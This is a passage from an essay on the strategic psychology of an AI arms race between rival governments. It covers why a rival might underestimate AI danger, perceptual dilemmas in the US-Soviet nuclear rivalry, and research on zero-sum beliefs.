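A rival may think the danger is low because it has seen different evidence, and this may be a better reason to expect it to race than that a false belief would help it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts about their familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as power. Among those less familiar with it, 41% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 29% of those who knew it better. This doesn't prove that learning about the danger changes minds, since people who already worry have more reason to read about it. But if a rival's low estimate of the danger comes from ignorance, its experts should be unfamiliar with the main arguments and test results, and their estimates should rise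 once they have seen them.

A rival may also know the danger and have different values. The Lowy Institute's prediction is of this kind, though fear of defeat gives a state a reason to build only if it expects the other side to build. To build against a rival that holds back, it must value winning highly. In Grace's game with a 50% chance of doom, it would have to value winning at more than 11, instead of 9. Telling such a state about the danger would achieve little. The best evidence of such values would be officials who accept a high probability of disaster and still want to go ahead, or a government that has run similar risks with its own people for the sake of power.

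Careful people can also disagree in good faith after reading the same research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that even people trying to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe. Their estimates may also differ because they cover different outcomes. Roussel and colleagues observe that typical forecasts of human extinction are around 5%, but they used 15% in their model because they also counted disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. A rival that sincerely thinks the danger is small should be able to explain why, and should act on that view even where doing so brings no advantage in the race. If its officials call advanced AI safe but refuse to let it run their own power grid, they probably don't believe it is safe.

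Finally, leaders may gain from racing while others bear the risk. Grace allowed that building dangerous AI might be good for the people who decide, perhaps because the harm comes later and they care a great deal about a chance of scientific success. Baliga and Sjöström describe a leader who enjoys the prestige of heading a nuclear state, or who builds new weapons to please an important constituency. This explanation works less well for a disaster that would soon kill the leaders too. An observer could test it by checking who benefits from the project, and whether its leaders become more cautious when more of the risk falls on them.

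If a rival held a false belief because it was useful, its estimate of the danger should fall when racing becomes more profitable, even without new evidence. An observer would still have to rule out that the rival's officials were saying what suited them without believing it.

### Who "we" are

Grace also complained about careless talk of what "we" should do about AI. She thought that people who say this usually mean the AI safety community, the United States, themselves, or themselves and their readers. She considered these choices arbitrary, and said they may not be the groups the speaker can most easily influence. Living in the United States probably gives someone a better chance of influencing its government than Estonia's, she wrote, but "not infinitely" better. If the groups a speaker identifies with have no good options, someone else may have one.

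Suppose the United States would pass laws to reduce the risk from AI if it did not fear that China would press ahead. Grace pointed out that China would then be in an excellent position to reduce the risk. It could propose that both countries slow down, and the United States would agree. People who ask only what the United States should do are likely to miss this, because they treat China's behaviour as fixed. More generally, a rival that would show restraint if it did not fear our racing has good reason to propose restraint itself.

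Such a proposal would be easy to make, and a government that intended to race anyway might make it too. Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can still help. In a simplified version of their model, a very tough government always arms, a normal one arms only if it is almost sure that the other will, and a fairly tough one prefers to do whatever the other does. The very tough and normal governments both send friendly messages, because they mainly want to keep the other side from arming. The fairly tough government sends a hostile message, because it would rather know what to expect. A friendly message therefore doesn't prove good intentions, but if governments that always arm are rare enough, talking can reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero. A side that is convinced its rival will race whatever happens cannot benefit, because no message would change its mind.

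## Whether a rival could gain by believing something false

Writers on strategy, evolution and economics have described several ways people might come to hold false beliefs that are useful to them. If any of these applies to a race to build something dangerous, there may be a better case than Grace allowed for expecting a rival to underestimate the danger.

A false belief can help the person who holds it when its effect depends on other people. A poker player who overrates his hand may win because the others fold, but a skydiver gains nothing by overrating his parachute. In a race to build a technology that may kill its builder, overconfidence may help a competitor if it makes the rival back down, but overconfidence about the technology's safety could be fatal.

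### Seeming not to understand

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published 1960) that being rational is not always an advantage. If a man says he will stab himself on the porch unless the householder gives him $10, he is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A threat is also useless against someone who cannot hear or understand it. Similarly, a government that seemed not to grasp the danger of AI might be hard to frighten out of building it.

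But a government could have the same advantage by only pretending not to see the danger, and it could still use an accurate estimate when deciding whether to build. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, recalled a chemist in a Joseph Conrad novel who walks safely past the London police because he carries explosives and they believe he would set them off. Their belief protects him, whatever he would really do. McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, likewise argued that opponents react to the madness they perceive in a leader, whether or not it is real.

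Pretending is difficult, however, and a sincere believer may be more convincing. Schelling thought a sophisticated negotiator might struggle to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. McManus cites research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that Richard Nixon, Nikita Khrushchev and the North Korean leadership all failed to persuade opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. But a government that sincerely underestimated the danger would build when it shouldn't. Schelling thought that becoming fanatical would be "a high price to pay" for convincing threats. He preferred the old tactic of burning the bridge behind one's army, which makes retreat impossible without requiring the general to believe anything false.

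Even a government that could perfectly fake blindness to the danger would probably be worse off for doing so in a race like the one Grace described. In her game with a 50% chance of doom, a player who expects the other to build does best by building too. The pretence would therefore bring on a race in which the government expected to lose 6, when it could have had 0. Where the game is not a stag hunt, seeming blind to the danger makes no difference, because the rival's best choice is the same either way. It might still help a government to demand payment for not building, or help if a second builder would add so much danger that the rival would rather not build.

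Research gives only limited support to the idea that leaders bargain better when others think they are mad. McManus argued that this reputation helps most when a leader seems to have extreme preferences about one issue, as Hitler at first seemed to have about uniting Germans, and can do harm when a leader seems not to weigh consequences. Her later statistical study, *Crazy like a Fox?* (2021), found that a reputation for madness makes it harder to deter challenges in general, while in a crisis it sometimes did harm and sometimes may have helped. She later corrected a coding error that changed all the main regression results, but most of the changes did not affect her conclusions. Schwartz's *Madman or Mad Genius* (2023) was somewhat more favourable to the tactic. Its five survey experiments found limited advantages against foreign adversaries but significant disadvantages at home.

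In a talk also called *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus explained that seeming mad makes a leader's threats more credible but his promises of peace less credible. That would make a pause much harder to negotiate, since few governments would trust a partner that seemed to see no danger.

### Overconfidence about winning

Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, showed how a sincere false belief could benefit its holder without fooling anyone else. In their model, two individuals can each claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the prize. Each claims the prize only if it thinks it is stronger, but neither can judge the other's strength exactly.

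An overconfident individual sometimes takes a prize that a stronger but more cautious rival has left unclaimed, and it doesn't walk away from fights it would have won. But it also gets into more fights that it loses, so overconfidence is an advantage only if the prize is large enough compared with the cost of fighting. In the simplest version of the model, everyone ends up overconfident when the value of the prize divided by the cost of a fight (r/c) is above 3/2. When errors about the rival's strength follow a normal distribution, the threshold falls to about 0.7, and below it individuals end up underconfident. With a prize worth 10, overconfidence wins out if the cost of a fight is 4 (a ratio of 2.5) but not if it is 20 (a ratio of 0.5).

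In this model, taking the prize is not dangerous, but we can add a danger by treating r as an expected value. Suppose taking the prize destroys the taker with probability p, a loss of 10, and otherwise yields a gain of 10. The prize is then worth 10 − 20p on average. If fighting means a loss of 4, overrating one's strength is still advantageous as long as p is below about 36%. Once p is above 50%, the prize is not worth taking even if nobody else wants it.

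A rival in a moderately dangerous race could well overestimate its chances of winning, which is a different mistake from thinking the technology is safe. Confidence can help a rival win because the other side may stay out of the contest, but it does not make a dangerous technology less likely to kill the people building it.

Overconfidence might still lead to complacency. Johnson and Fowler list both an inflated view of one's own abilities and a sense of invulnerability to risk among the illusions most people have. They suggest that a bias which helped in past contests may persist where it no longer does. In their model the bias grows with uncertainty, and they expect it to be especially common with new technologies and untested enemies. Leaders who owe their careers to bold gambles, whether in the rival's country or one's own, might therefore be complacent about AI, even though complacency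 does them no good there.

### Groups that avoid bad news

People may also believe something false because the truth is unpleasant. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models a group working on a joint project whose members all receive the same news about the project's prospects. When the news is bad, each member can accept it and stop, or ignore it and carry on. Ignoring it lets them stay hopeful for a while but risks a worse decision.

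How tempted people are to ignore bad news depends on how others respond to it. When others are too optimistic and so work harder on something still worth doing, their effort makes the news less bad and easier to accept. But if their optimism leads them deeper into a disaster, the truth becomes more frightening and more people deny it. Bénabou called this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

Let q be the chance of good news, H the project's value after good news, L its negative value after bad news, and d the share of each member's result that depends on the others. If members care about hope neither too much nor too little, the group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial when

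(1 − q)(H − L) < d|L|.

The right-hand side is the harm a member suffers from other people's delusion. If good news has an 80% chance, H is 1 and L is −1, the left-hand side is 0.4. The condition then holds for a group whose members depend on one another for 60% of their results, but not if they do for only 30%. In the first group, everyone may ignore a warning that each would have accepted if the others had.

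Bénabou found that subordinates tend to copy their leaders' denial, because they suffer more from a leader's mistakes than the leader does from theirs. Group members may ignore or even punish someone who brings bad news. Projects are most vulnerable to this kind of denial when they involve new, complex technologies that usually pay well but have a small chance of disaster, and when the people involved cannot easily get out. A national AI project could easily fit that description.

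This kind of denial can survive even when the danger falls on the believer. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock. They could have sold at nearly any point, but most never did. Before the 2008 financial crisis, mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than real estate lawyers were. People who only pretended to believe in rising prices would have kept their own money out. Both cases ended badly, though, and hindsight can make an ordinary misjudgement look like denial. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied such thinking across a whole firm or market.

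A greater danger does not reliably make people more realistic. In the model, sufficiently bad news can end a shared delusion, but it can also push a realistic group into denial if its members' fates are closely tied.

A rival government could therefore sincerely underestimate the danger of AI and race harder as a result. But it would do so to avoid a painful truth, and the belief would leave it worse off. The same reasoning applies between governments, because two governments that face a shared catastrophe depend on each other's judgment much as colleagues do. If one is convinced that the other will deny the danger and keep building, it will find evidence of danger more frightening, and could become more likely to deny the danger itself.

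### When the most optimistic act

Optimists can also end up in charge of a dangerous project without anyone deceiving themselves. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered several parties who all want what is best for everyone and can each take a step that affects them all. Each party honestly estimates the value of the step and takes it if the estimate is above 0. Some estimates are too high and others too low, but one party's overestimate can be enough for the step to happen.

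Suppose the true value of the step is −1 and the errors in the parties' estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each party then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the step for a good one. The chance that at least one of them takes it is about 29% with two parties, 50% with four and 82% with ten. Self-interested parties have a similar problem at auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated what the item is worth.

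This mechanism also operates when the danger falls on whoever acts, because it doesn't require the optimist to gain anything. Parties that underestimate the danger go ahead while those that see it hold back. The calculation assumes that the parties' errors are independent. Governments that rely on the same published research tend to make the same mistakes, so each additional government adds less risk than the calculation implies.

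The argument implies that some party will act on too low an estimate of the danger, but it gives no reason to assume that this will be any particular government, such as China's. If one country has started building while others with similar incentives held back, that is some evidence that it thinks the danger is lower than they do. This also applies to one's own country if it was the one that started.

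Bostrom and colleagues give an example from the atomic bomb. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. His unusually high estimate of the enemy's progress had much the same effect as an unusually low estimate of the weapon's danger would have had.

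Organisations can select optimists too. Bénabou describes a model by Eric Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it. Suppose that half the staff of a laboratory think its work is very dangerous and half don't. If 20% of the worried staff and 5% of the others leave each year, and nobody replaces them, the worried share falls from 50% to about 30% in five years. The staff are then more confident on average, although nobody has changed their mind. Promoting only enthusiasts would have a similar effect on the laboratory's leadership.

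### Applying the same reasoning at home

It can therefore be reasonable to expect a rival to underestimate the danger if there are signs of one of these processes. For example, the rival's officials might punish people who report accidents, or its worried scientists might have resigned. Such signs would justify the expectation whether or not underestimating the danger helped the rival to race. They are also worth looking for in one's own laboratories and ministries, where they are easier to check.

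Expecting a rival to hold false beliefs that benefit it becomes an excuse when people infer those beliefs only from their usefulness, or assume that their own side is immune. This excuse is convenient for companies that profit from a race, and it can make talks seem pointless. *Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen* (Campbell-Seremetis, 2020) describes an experiment by Emily Pronin and colleagues. Participants who read that terrorists were biased and irrational were more likely to favour military action, and less likely to favour diplomacy, than those who read that terrorists were rational. Campbell-Seremetis cautioned that people may not reason about states as they do about terrorists.

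The argument from selection applies to every party, so each has reason to be cautious. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high a party's estimate of a step's value should be before it takes the step, given that it may be the most optimistic party. If the true values of possible steps average 0 and vary about as much as the errors in the estimates, the estimate should be above 0 when there is only one party, above 0.54 when there are two, and above 1 when there are four.

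Correcting for denial on both sides can also change which game the players are in. Suppose a government's experts put the chance of doom at 40%, and its officials assume that groupthink has lowered the rival's estimate by 20 percentage points. If groupthink has lowered their own experts' estimate by the same amount, the true figure is 60%. At 60%, Grace's game changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a stag hunt. If the rival still believes 40% and builds, the government does better to build too, losing 7 instead of 10. But if both came to believe 60%, and each trusted the other to hold back, neither would lose anything.

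## Misreading what the rival wants

Two governments can agree about how dangerous a weapon is and still misjudge what the other wants. Each might gladly give the weapon up if the other did too, yet believe that the other hopes to be the only one armed. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1985) argued that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union might be such a misunderstanding, which he called a perceptual dilemma.

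### The game each side thinks it is playing

In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, Plous (1993) set out three conditions for a perceptual dilemma: both sides prefer mutual arms reductions to any other outcome, both want above all to avoid disarming while the other side arms, and each believes the other would most like to arm while its rival disarms.

The first two conditions make the real game a stag hunt. In the tables below, 4 is a side's favourite outcome and 1 its least favourite, and A's ranking comes first. Plous's conditions don't specify which outcomes rank 2 and 3, so those ranks in the first table come from Jervis's model of the security dilemma, as reproduced in O'Neill's *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (1990).

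| What both sides really want | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A knows its own ranking but is wrong about B's:

| What A thinks they want | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the second table, B does better by arming whatever A does. A therefore expects B to arm, and would rather arm too (2) than disarm alone (1). B makes the same mistake about A. Both end up with their third choice, although both could have had their first.

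In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side's suspicion of the other is correct, so learning what the other wants would not stop either from arming. In a perceptual dilemma, that knowledge could end the race. Plous thought a clear series of disarmament steps with a time limit might end it, and had already tested unconditional cooperation as an opening move in an experiment (Plous, 1987). Both sides arm in either game, so an observer can't tell which one they are in by counting missiles.

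As in Grace's game, merely suspecting that B will arm can give A reason to arm. If the ranks stand for actual payoffs, A does better to arm as soon as it thinks B is more likely than not to do so.

Laboratory games suggest that people attack out of this kind of fear. In the experiments in *War or Peace?*, Chinese, Japanese and American students could strike first at someone from another country. They struck more to defend themselves than out of a wish to attack, and seemed to do so because they expected the other player to strike soon. National stereotypes affected how often the Chinese and Japanese students struck, but the American students did not show the bias the researchers had predicted.

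Psychologists use the term "meta-perceptions" for one group's beliefs about what another group thinks or wants. A government can also be wrong about what its rival thinks of it. O'Neill describes Steven Kull's theory of why the superpowers built far more nuclear weapons than they needed to deter an attack. In Kull's account, each side knew that nuclear superiority had no military use, and knew that its rival understood this. But neither was sure its rival realized that it understood this too. A government in that position might build useless missiles for fear that its rival would otherwise expect it to feel weak and give way. O'Neill worked out sets of beliefs that would lead both sides to build.

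### Asking politicians

Plous could not settle the matter by looking at the weapons, so he turned to what people said they wanted. For his 1985 paper, he surveyed the US Senate and a group of stand-ins for Soviet political elites, and he reviewed American and Soviet political declarations. He concluded that the two sides saw the payoffs differently and that neither saw them accurately.

Senators could say directly what they thought the Soviet Union wanted. Judging whether they had misread it requires knowing what Soviet leaders wanted, and no stand-in could report the private preferences of the Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Communist Party. What senators said about their own side is not much more reliable. Wanting both countries to disarm sounds better than wanting only the other one to, so a senator who privately preferred American superiority had good reason not to say so.

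In 1993 Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders preferred, and presented their answers as further evidence of a perceptual dilemma. These legislators had less need to make either superpower look good, but Australia and Israel were both on friendly terms with the United States, and the legislators were guessing at the leaders' preferences.

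Researchers also questioned Australian federal parliamentarians and people from the Chamber of Commerce, the army and peace groups, but these respondents more often described a Prisoner's Dilemma than a perceptual dilemma. The groups differed somewhat, but many respondents thought that both superpowers were aggressive and that nuclear war was not unlikely. Outsiders may share the superpowers' mistakes about each other, so their answers don't show whether Plous was right, whichever dilemma they describe.

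Plous accepted that Soviet and American preferences had resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma for much of the Cold War, and argued only that recent evidence fitted a perceptual dilemma better. If so, each government had been right for decades to think that the other would rather arm alone than have both sides disarm. Each may later have failed to notice that the other had changed, which is easier to excuse than imagining a threat that never existed.

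American suspicion of the Soviets over the hydrogen bomb may have been justified. American leaders believed that if the Soviets had developed it first, they would have tested it and tried to profit from their lead. The social psychologist Morton Deutsch thought the Americans were probably right. He saw the contest as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side was tempted to get ahead as well as afraid of falling behind.

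### What the superpowers assumed about each other

*Perceived Images* (Frei, 1986) compares what the Soviet and US governments officially assumed about each other. Daniel Frei, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, wrote the study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. He worked mainly from official statements of the previous five years, and interviewed officials in Moscow and Washington about matters the documents did not cover. He applied the same checklist of topics to both countries. The table gives some of the results.

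| | Soviet view of the United States | American view of the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Its aim** | To destroy communism and gain military superiority | To dominate the world |
| **Can we trust it?** | No, it is predictably unreliable | No, it lies and exploits surprise |
| **Why it negotiates** | To calm critics at home | To make the West complacent and divide it |
| **When it will sign a treaty** | When the shifting balance of forces compels it | When American pressure forces it |
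| **How it sees us** | It spreads a lie about a Soviet threat to justify military spending | It is partly realistic, but assumes the worst and hates the West |

Each government also accused the other of planning a surprise nuclear attack. Frei called one pattern in these accusations a "mirror image", a term he traced to work by White in 1965. Each side describes itself as peaceful and the other as the opposite. He distinguished this from "double-think", in which both sides do the same thing and each condemns it only in the other. For instance, the Soviet Union said its warships in distant seas protected national liberation movements, while American warships propped up reactionary regimes. The United States said its own ships protected allies and calmed tensions, while Soviet ships were a sign of military imperialism.

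Both governments said they judged the other by its deeds and not its words. But in a perceptual dilemma both sides are arming, so the deeds seem to confirm each side's mistaken belief about what the other wants.

Restraint did not do much to reassure the other side either. When the United States had the superiority to launch a nuclear attack but held back, the Soviet Union attributed this to its own resistance rather than to American goodwill. American officials similarly assumed that the Soviet Union would exploit any opportunity unless someone stopped it. Frei called this reasoning the "bad faith model". It leaves a rival no way to prove that it is peaceful, because restraint is taken as evidence that pressure works.

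The bottom row of the table suggests another reason neither side reassured the other. Soviet officials treated American talk of a Soviet threat largely as an excuse for military spending, although they accepted that some of the fear was real. A government that thinks its rival is only pretending to be afraid will see little point in reassuring it.

Frei's evidence fits Plous's third condition well, since each government officially believed that the other wanted superiority. It also seems to fit the first, because both said they wanted fair and equal disarmament, but a government that hoped to arm alone would say the same. Frei himself cautioned that he had studied what the governments declared, not how they behaved, and thought that in practice there was more room for cooperation than the statements implied. The statements also came from a tense period. In the early 1970s, he noted, the two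 sides had paid more attention to what they could do together.

Two rivals can make the same accusation against each other and both be right. Each superpower thought that the other would make concessions only under pressure and that the other was trying to negotiate from strength. Both were right about the second point. Frei also found real disagreements behind the matching accusations. The Soviet Union, for example, wanted the global balance to keep shifting towards socialism, and the United States wanted to stop that shift.

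The two sides also disagreed about verification. The United States wanted thorough inspections to verify any treaty, but Soviet officials regarded such inspections as interference and legalised spying. Two governments could both sincerely rank "mutual disarmament" first, yet each prefer an arms race to the only kind of disarmament the other would accept. Researchers who asked only about disarmament in general would then mistake a real obstacle for a perceptual dilemma.

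### When the suspicion is right

The psychiatrist Jerome Frank wrote in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Psychology of Power* (1986) that groups in conflict, whoever they are, come to see each other as warlike, cruel and treacherous. He said this image had been correct for societies that glorified conquest, from the Assyrians to the Nazis. Frank thought it could also become correct, because each side grows treacherous in fighting an enemy it considers treacherous. In this way, a perceptual dilemma could turn into a Prisoner's Dilemma if years of rivalry taught both sides to want the upper hand.

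A leader's own account of his aims is unreliable. In an experiment from *How defense rhetoric escalates intergroup conflict*, people read excerpts from leaders' speeches and were rewarded for correctly judging whether each speaker was defending the existing order or attacking to change it. Half the excerpts came from each kind of leader. Participants recognised 69% of the defenders but only 46% of the attackers, so when they judged a speaker to be a defender, they were right only about 56% of the time. These readers were too trusting, which is the opposite of the error in a perceptual dilemma. People might well be less trusting when judging a long-standing enemy of their own country.

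Some analysts think American policymakers also trust rivals too much. An essay from NIPP (2026), a think tank that works on US defence policy, argues that adversaries arm mainly because of their hostile political goals and use arms control to gain advantages over the United States. On this view, American faith in agreements that benefit both sides has led to bad results for a century. A record of disappointing treaties fits this view, but it could also arise if both sides wanted the treaties to work and each hedged because it expected the other to cheat. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what the adversary would have done if it had trusted the United States to comply.

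### The United States and China

American opinion of China has changed quickly before. Frank cited polls in which about 75% of Americans saw China as a hostile power in 1976, and the same share saw it as a friendly power or close ally in 1982, even though its leaders were still communists who had treated their own people ruthlessly. He explained that countries can quickly become friends once they discover that both gain much more from cooperation than from hostility. The polls may therefore reflect a real change in the two countries' interests rather than the correction of a mistake.

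By March 2026 the United States and China were again describing each other in similar terms. In *US and China both believe the other is a declining power*, a report for NPR, Emily Feng (2026) found Chinese experts who thought that debt, political division and lost manufacturing were weakening the United States. Some Americans pointed to China's indebted provinces and unsold houses, and concluded that this was the time to put pressure on China. David Lampton, an American scholar of US-China relations, described a "mirror image process" in which each country sees the other's security strategy as fundamentally opposed to its own interests. China suspects the United States of trying to contain its growth, and the United States believes that China wants to dominate it.

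The experts' remarks are not enough to show a perceptual dilemma. Feng interviewed a handful of specialists about the rivalry in general, who did not rank the outcomes of an arms race or guess how the other government would rank them. Wang Dong of Peking University did say Americans tend to mistake China's national development for a threat. Wang Wen of Renmin University was sure China would one day be the world's most powerful country, but said it would not become a hegemon like the United States. An American who believed him about China's present intentions might still worry about what a stronger China would want later.

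The beliefs about decline are easier to test than those about hostility, because each country could be right that the other is hostile, but they cannot both be gaining on each other. Jonathan Czin, a former China specialist at the CIA, told Feng that each country seems to think time is on its side. A government that expects to pull ahead anyway has less reason to hurry. It also has less reason to make an agreement now, because it expects better terms later.

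## Why people see rivalry as zero-sum

In a perceptual dilemma, each side would welcome mutual restraint but doubts that its rival would. Someone who thinks the rivalry is zero-sum has no reason to ask whether the rival would welcome it, because they assume that any agreement the rival liked would be bad for their own side.

### Telling the belief apart from similar attitudes

Psychologists usually measure zero-sum belief by asking people how far they agree with general statements. For *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) asked about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023 how far they agreed with four such statements. One was that when one country makes more money from international trade, the other generally makes less. The other three applied the same idea to ethnic groups, income classes, and citizens and non-citizens.

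People who agreed with one of the four statements, which covered ethnicity, citizenship, trade and income, tended to agree with the others, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.57. Some people therefore do tend to see the world as zero-sum in general. But even with the strongest correlation, answers to one statement account for only about a third of the variation in answers to another. Democrats were more zero-sum about ethnicity, trade and income, while Republicans were more zero-sum about citizenship. A general score is a weak guide to what someone thinks about a particular rivalry, and none of the statements mentioned weapons.

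A zero-sum belief can be correct. Two hostile navies, for example, cannot both control the same strait. Researchers can call the belief a bias only when they know that one side can gain without the other losing, and they can be much surer of that in a shop or a classroom than in an arms race.

Disliking a rival is also different from seeing the rivalry as zero-sum. A man may be pleased that a neighbour he hates has a leaking roof, while knowing that he gains nothing from it. Two sisters who are fond of each other may bid for the same painting, knowing that only one can have it. In UBC Psychology's *New research*, researcher Andrews Fearon also separates the zero-sum mindset from competitiveness, because the mindset is a belief about how people succeed, and a person can hold it without being especially competitive.

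A preference for relative gain is harder to tell apart from zero-sum belief. Someone who would rather have 5 while a rival has 2 than have 8 while the rival has 9 will accept less to be ahead, but need not believe anything false. *Zero-sum bias* (Meegan, 2010) describes a 1978 experiment by Brewer and Silver in which people chose money rewards for one member of their own group and one member of another. They favoured choices that put their own member furthest ahead, even when a different choice would have given that member more. Meegan attributed this to zero-sum thinking, but the participants could see that both members stood to gain, so they may simply have cared about the gap. If so, pointing out that both sides could gain more would not have changed their minds.

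### Assuming that the pie is fixed

Suppose two countries are negotiating over missile numbers and inspections. Getting its way on numbers is worth 8 points to country A, and getting its way on inspections is worth 2. Country B has the opposite priorities. If they split the difference on both issues, each gets 5 points. If A gets its way on numbers and B on inspections, each gets 8. But if A assumes B has the same priorities, it will think that B must lose whatever A gains on either issue, and it won't look for the better deal.

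Negotiators often assume that the other party's interests are directly opposed to their own, which researchers call the fixed-pie bias. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social Perception in Negotiation*, questioned people before, during and after bargaining sessions. Most began with this assumption, and those who learned early on that it was wrong tended to get better results. *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs* (Davidai and Tepper, 2023), a review of the research, reports that negotiators are less prone to the bias when they have to explain their reasoning and more prone to it when they expect a competitive opponent. Arms negotiators usually expect a competitive opponent, so the second finding probably applies to them.

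Meegan looked for the same assumption among students at the University of Guelph in Canada, which forbids instructors to ration high grades, so one student's A does not reduce anyone else's chance of getting one. He showed 556 students the grades of 19 imaginary classmates who had given presentations, and asked them to predict the twentieth student's grade. Half saw mostly high grades and half saw an even spread. Mostly high grades suggest an easy task or a generous marker, so they should have raised expectations. Instead, about 24% of the students who saw them predicted a D or an F, compared with 4% of those who saw the even spread (percentages calculated from Meegan's reported statistics). Still, half of the students who saw mostly high grades predicted an A or a B, so most of that group did not predict as if the high grades had run out.

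In a second experiment, with 308 students, mostly low grades did not lead people to predict a high one, which counts against the explanation that participants in the first had simply expected the grades to even out. Meegan concluded that people are more alert to how others' gains might hurt them than to how others' losses might help them. In a third experiment, with 368 students, reminding students of the grading policy reduced predictions of a D or an F from about 22% to 8%. Meegan acknowledged that students have some reason to be wary, since a class in which nearly everyone does very well is rare.

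Rivals' zero-sum beliefs seem to be one-sided. *The psychology of asymmetric zero-sum beliefs* (Roberts and Davidai, 2022) found that people more readily believe that others gain at their expense than that they gain at others' expense. This held in international relations, negotiations and party politics. A government that thought this way would see its rival's new missiles as a loss to itself but would not see its own as a loss to the rival. It would then be surprised when the rival responded, and the security dilemma would get worse.

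People can also overlook mutual gains in ordinary shopping. Economists hold that a voluntary exchange normally benefits both parties, since either could have refused it. Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2021), in *Win–win denial*, found that people often disagree. An earlier report on the research, *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking* (2018), describes a study in which 86 people read about twelve exchanges, such as Sally paying Tony $30 for a shirt, and rated how much better or worse off each party was afterwards. Most participants (88%) thought that at least one exchange had produced no overall gain.

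That figure makes the belief sound more common than it was. On average, participants gave this answer for only about 1.5 of the eight purchases, though for 2.1 of the four barters. They also said the buyer ended up worse off about five times as often as they said the seller did. For the shirt, 54% thought both parties had gained and 38% thought only Tony had, according to the supplement to *Win–Win Denial* (2021). The researchers, quoted in Econlib's *Win-Win Denial*, reply to people who find such results encouraging that nearly everyone should have said both parties gained.

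Some participants may only have thought that $30 was too much for a shirt, which is a judgement about Sally rather than about trade. In the barters, participants often thought that neither trader had gained, so they weren't assuming that one had profited from the other. When the researchers gave a reason for each exchange, the share who thought at least one exchange brought no overall gain fell from 88% to about 40%. It fell about as far when the reason was merely that Sally wanted the shirt. Many participants apparently had not asked why she would buy it. Someone who assumes that a rival would sign a treaty only to gain an advantage may likewise not have asked what else the rival could want from it.

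### What encourages the belief

Davidai and Tepper argue that people are more likely to see a situation as zero-sum when they feel threatened, when they think resources are scarce, or when they haven't thought the matter through. Rivalry with a powerful country can easily produce all three conditions. Americans often believe that China gains at the expense of the United States, but are less inclined to believe that it gains at the expense of other countries. Americans became less likely to see relations with China as zero-sum when researchers assured them that the United States was ahead. The assurance did not change how much the two countries could gain from each other, so the participants' first answers must have partly reflected how threatened they felt.

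People may also learn zero-sum beliefs from experience. Chinoy and colleagues point out that land, livestock and status really are limited in a small society with little economic growth, and that people who learn a zero-sum outlook there may keep it after conditions improve. In their survey, Americans were less zero-sum if their families had risen economically and more so if they had enslaved ancestors. In survey data from 72 countries, they also found less zero-sum belief among people who had grown up during faster economic growth. *Zero-Sum Beliefs Across Age and Generations* (2025), which used answers from 207,171 people, found that the belief weakens with age and is also weaker in the older generation. Some of this research may not hold up. In *Economic Conditions Constitute Zero-Sum Beliefs as a Predictive and Classifiable Cognitive Structure*, Jingxuan, Changhao and colleagues (2026)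 found little evidence that the original findings they examined could be replicated, though they too concluded that economic conditions shape the belief.

Countries whose people hold stronger zero-sum beliefs spend a larger share of their budgets on the military, according to Davidai and Tepper. Dangerous neighbours could explain both, since they give a country good reason to arm and to think that others gain at its expense, so the correlation does not show that the belief causes arms races. Nor do people always compete when they think a situation is zero-sum. *The fear of conflict leads people to systematically avoid potentially valuable zero-sum situations* reports this avoidance in experiments whose participants included MBA students and negotiators. A country cannot move away from its neighbours the way a job applicant can avoid a contest by applying elsewhere.

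When people describe a conflict in detail, most do not describe it as zero-sum. Halevy, Chou and Murnighan (2012), in *Mind Games*, asked people to represent a conflict as a table of payoffs like those in game theory. If each side ranks four outcomes without ties, there are 576 possible tables, yet more than 70% of participants produced one of four games. Three were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt and Chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both do worst if neither does. In the fourth, both do best by cooperating, and a player would refuse only to finish ahead of the other. In all four games, both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual conflict, so they have something to negotiate about.

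Across 12 studies with 2,615 participants, *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (Yang, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that people overestimate how zero-sum other people's beliefs are, and that this makes them less cooperative. The paper attributes the mistake to a tendency to think of others as purely self-interested. In a stag hunt, where each side does best to cooperate only if the other does too, that mistake could be enough to start a race.

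### Unequal gains from trade

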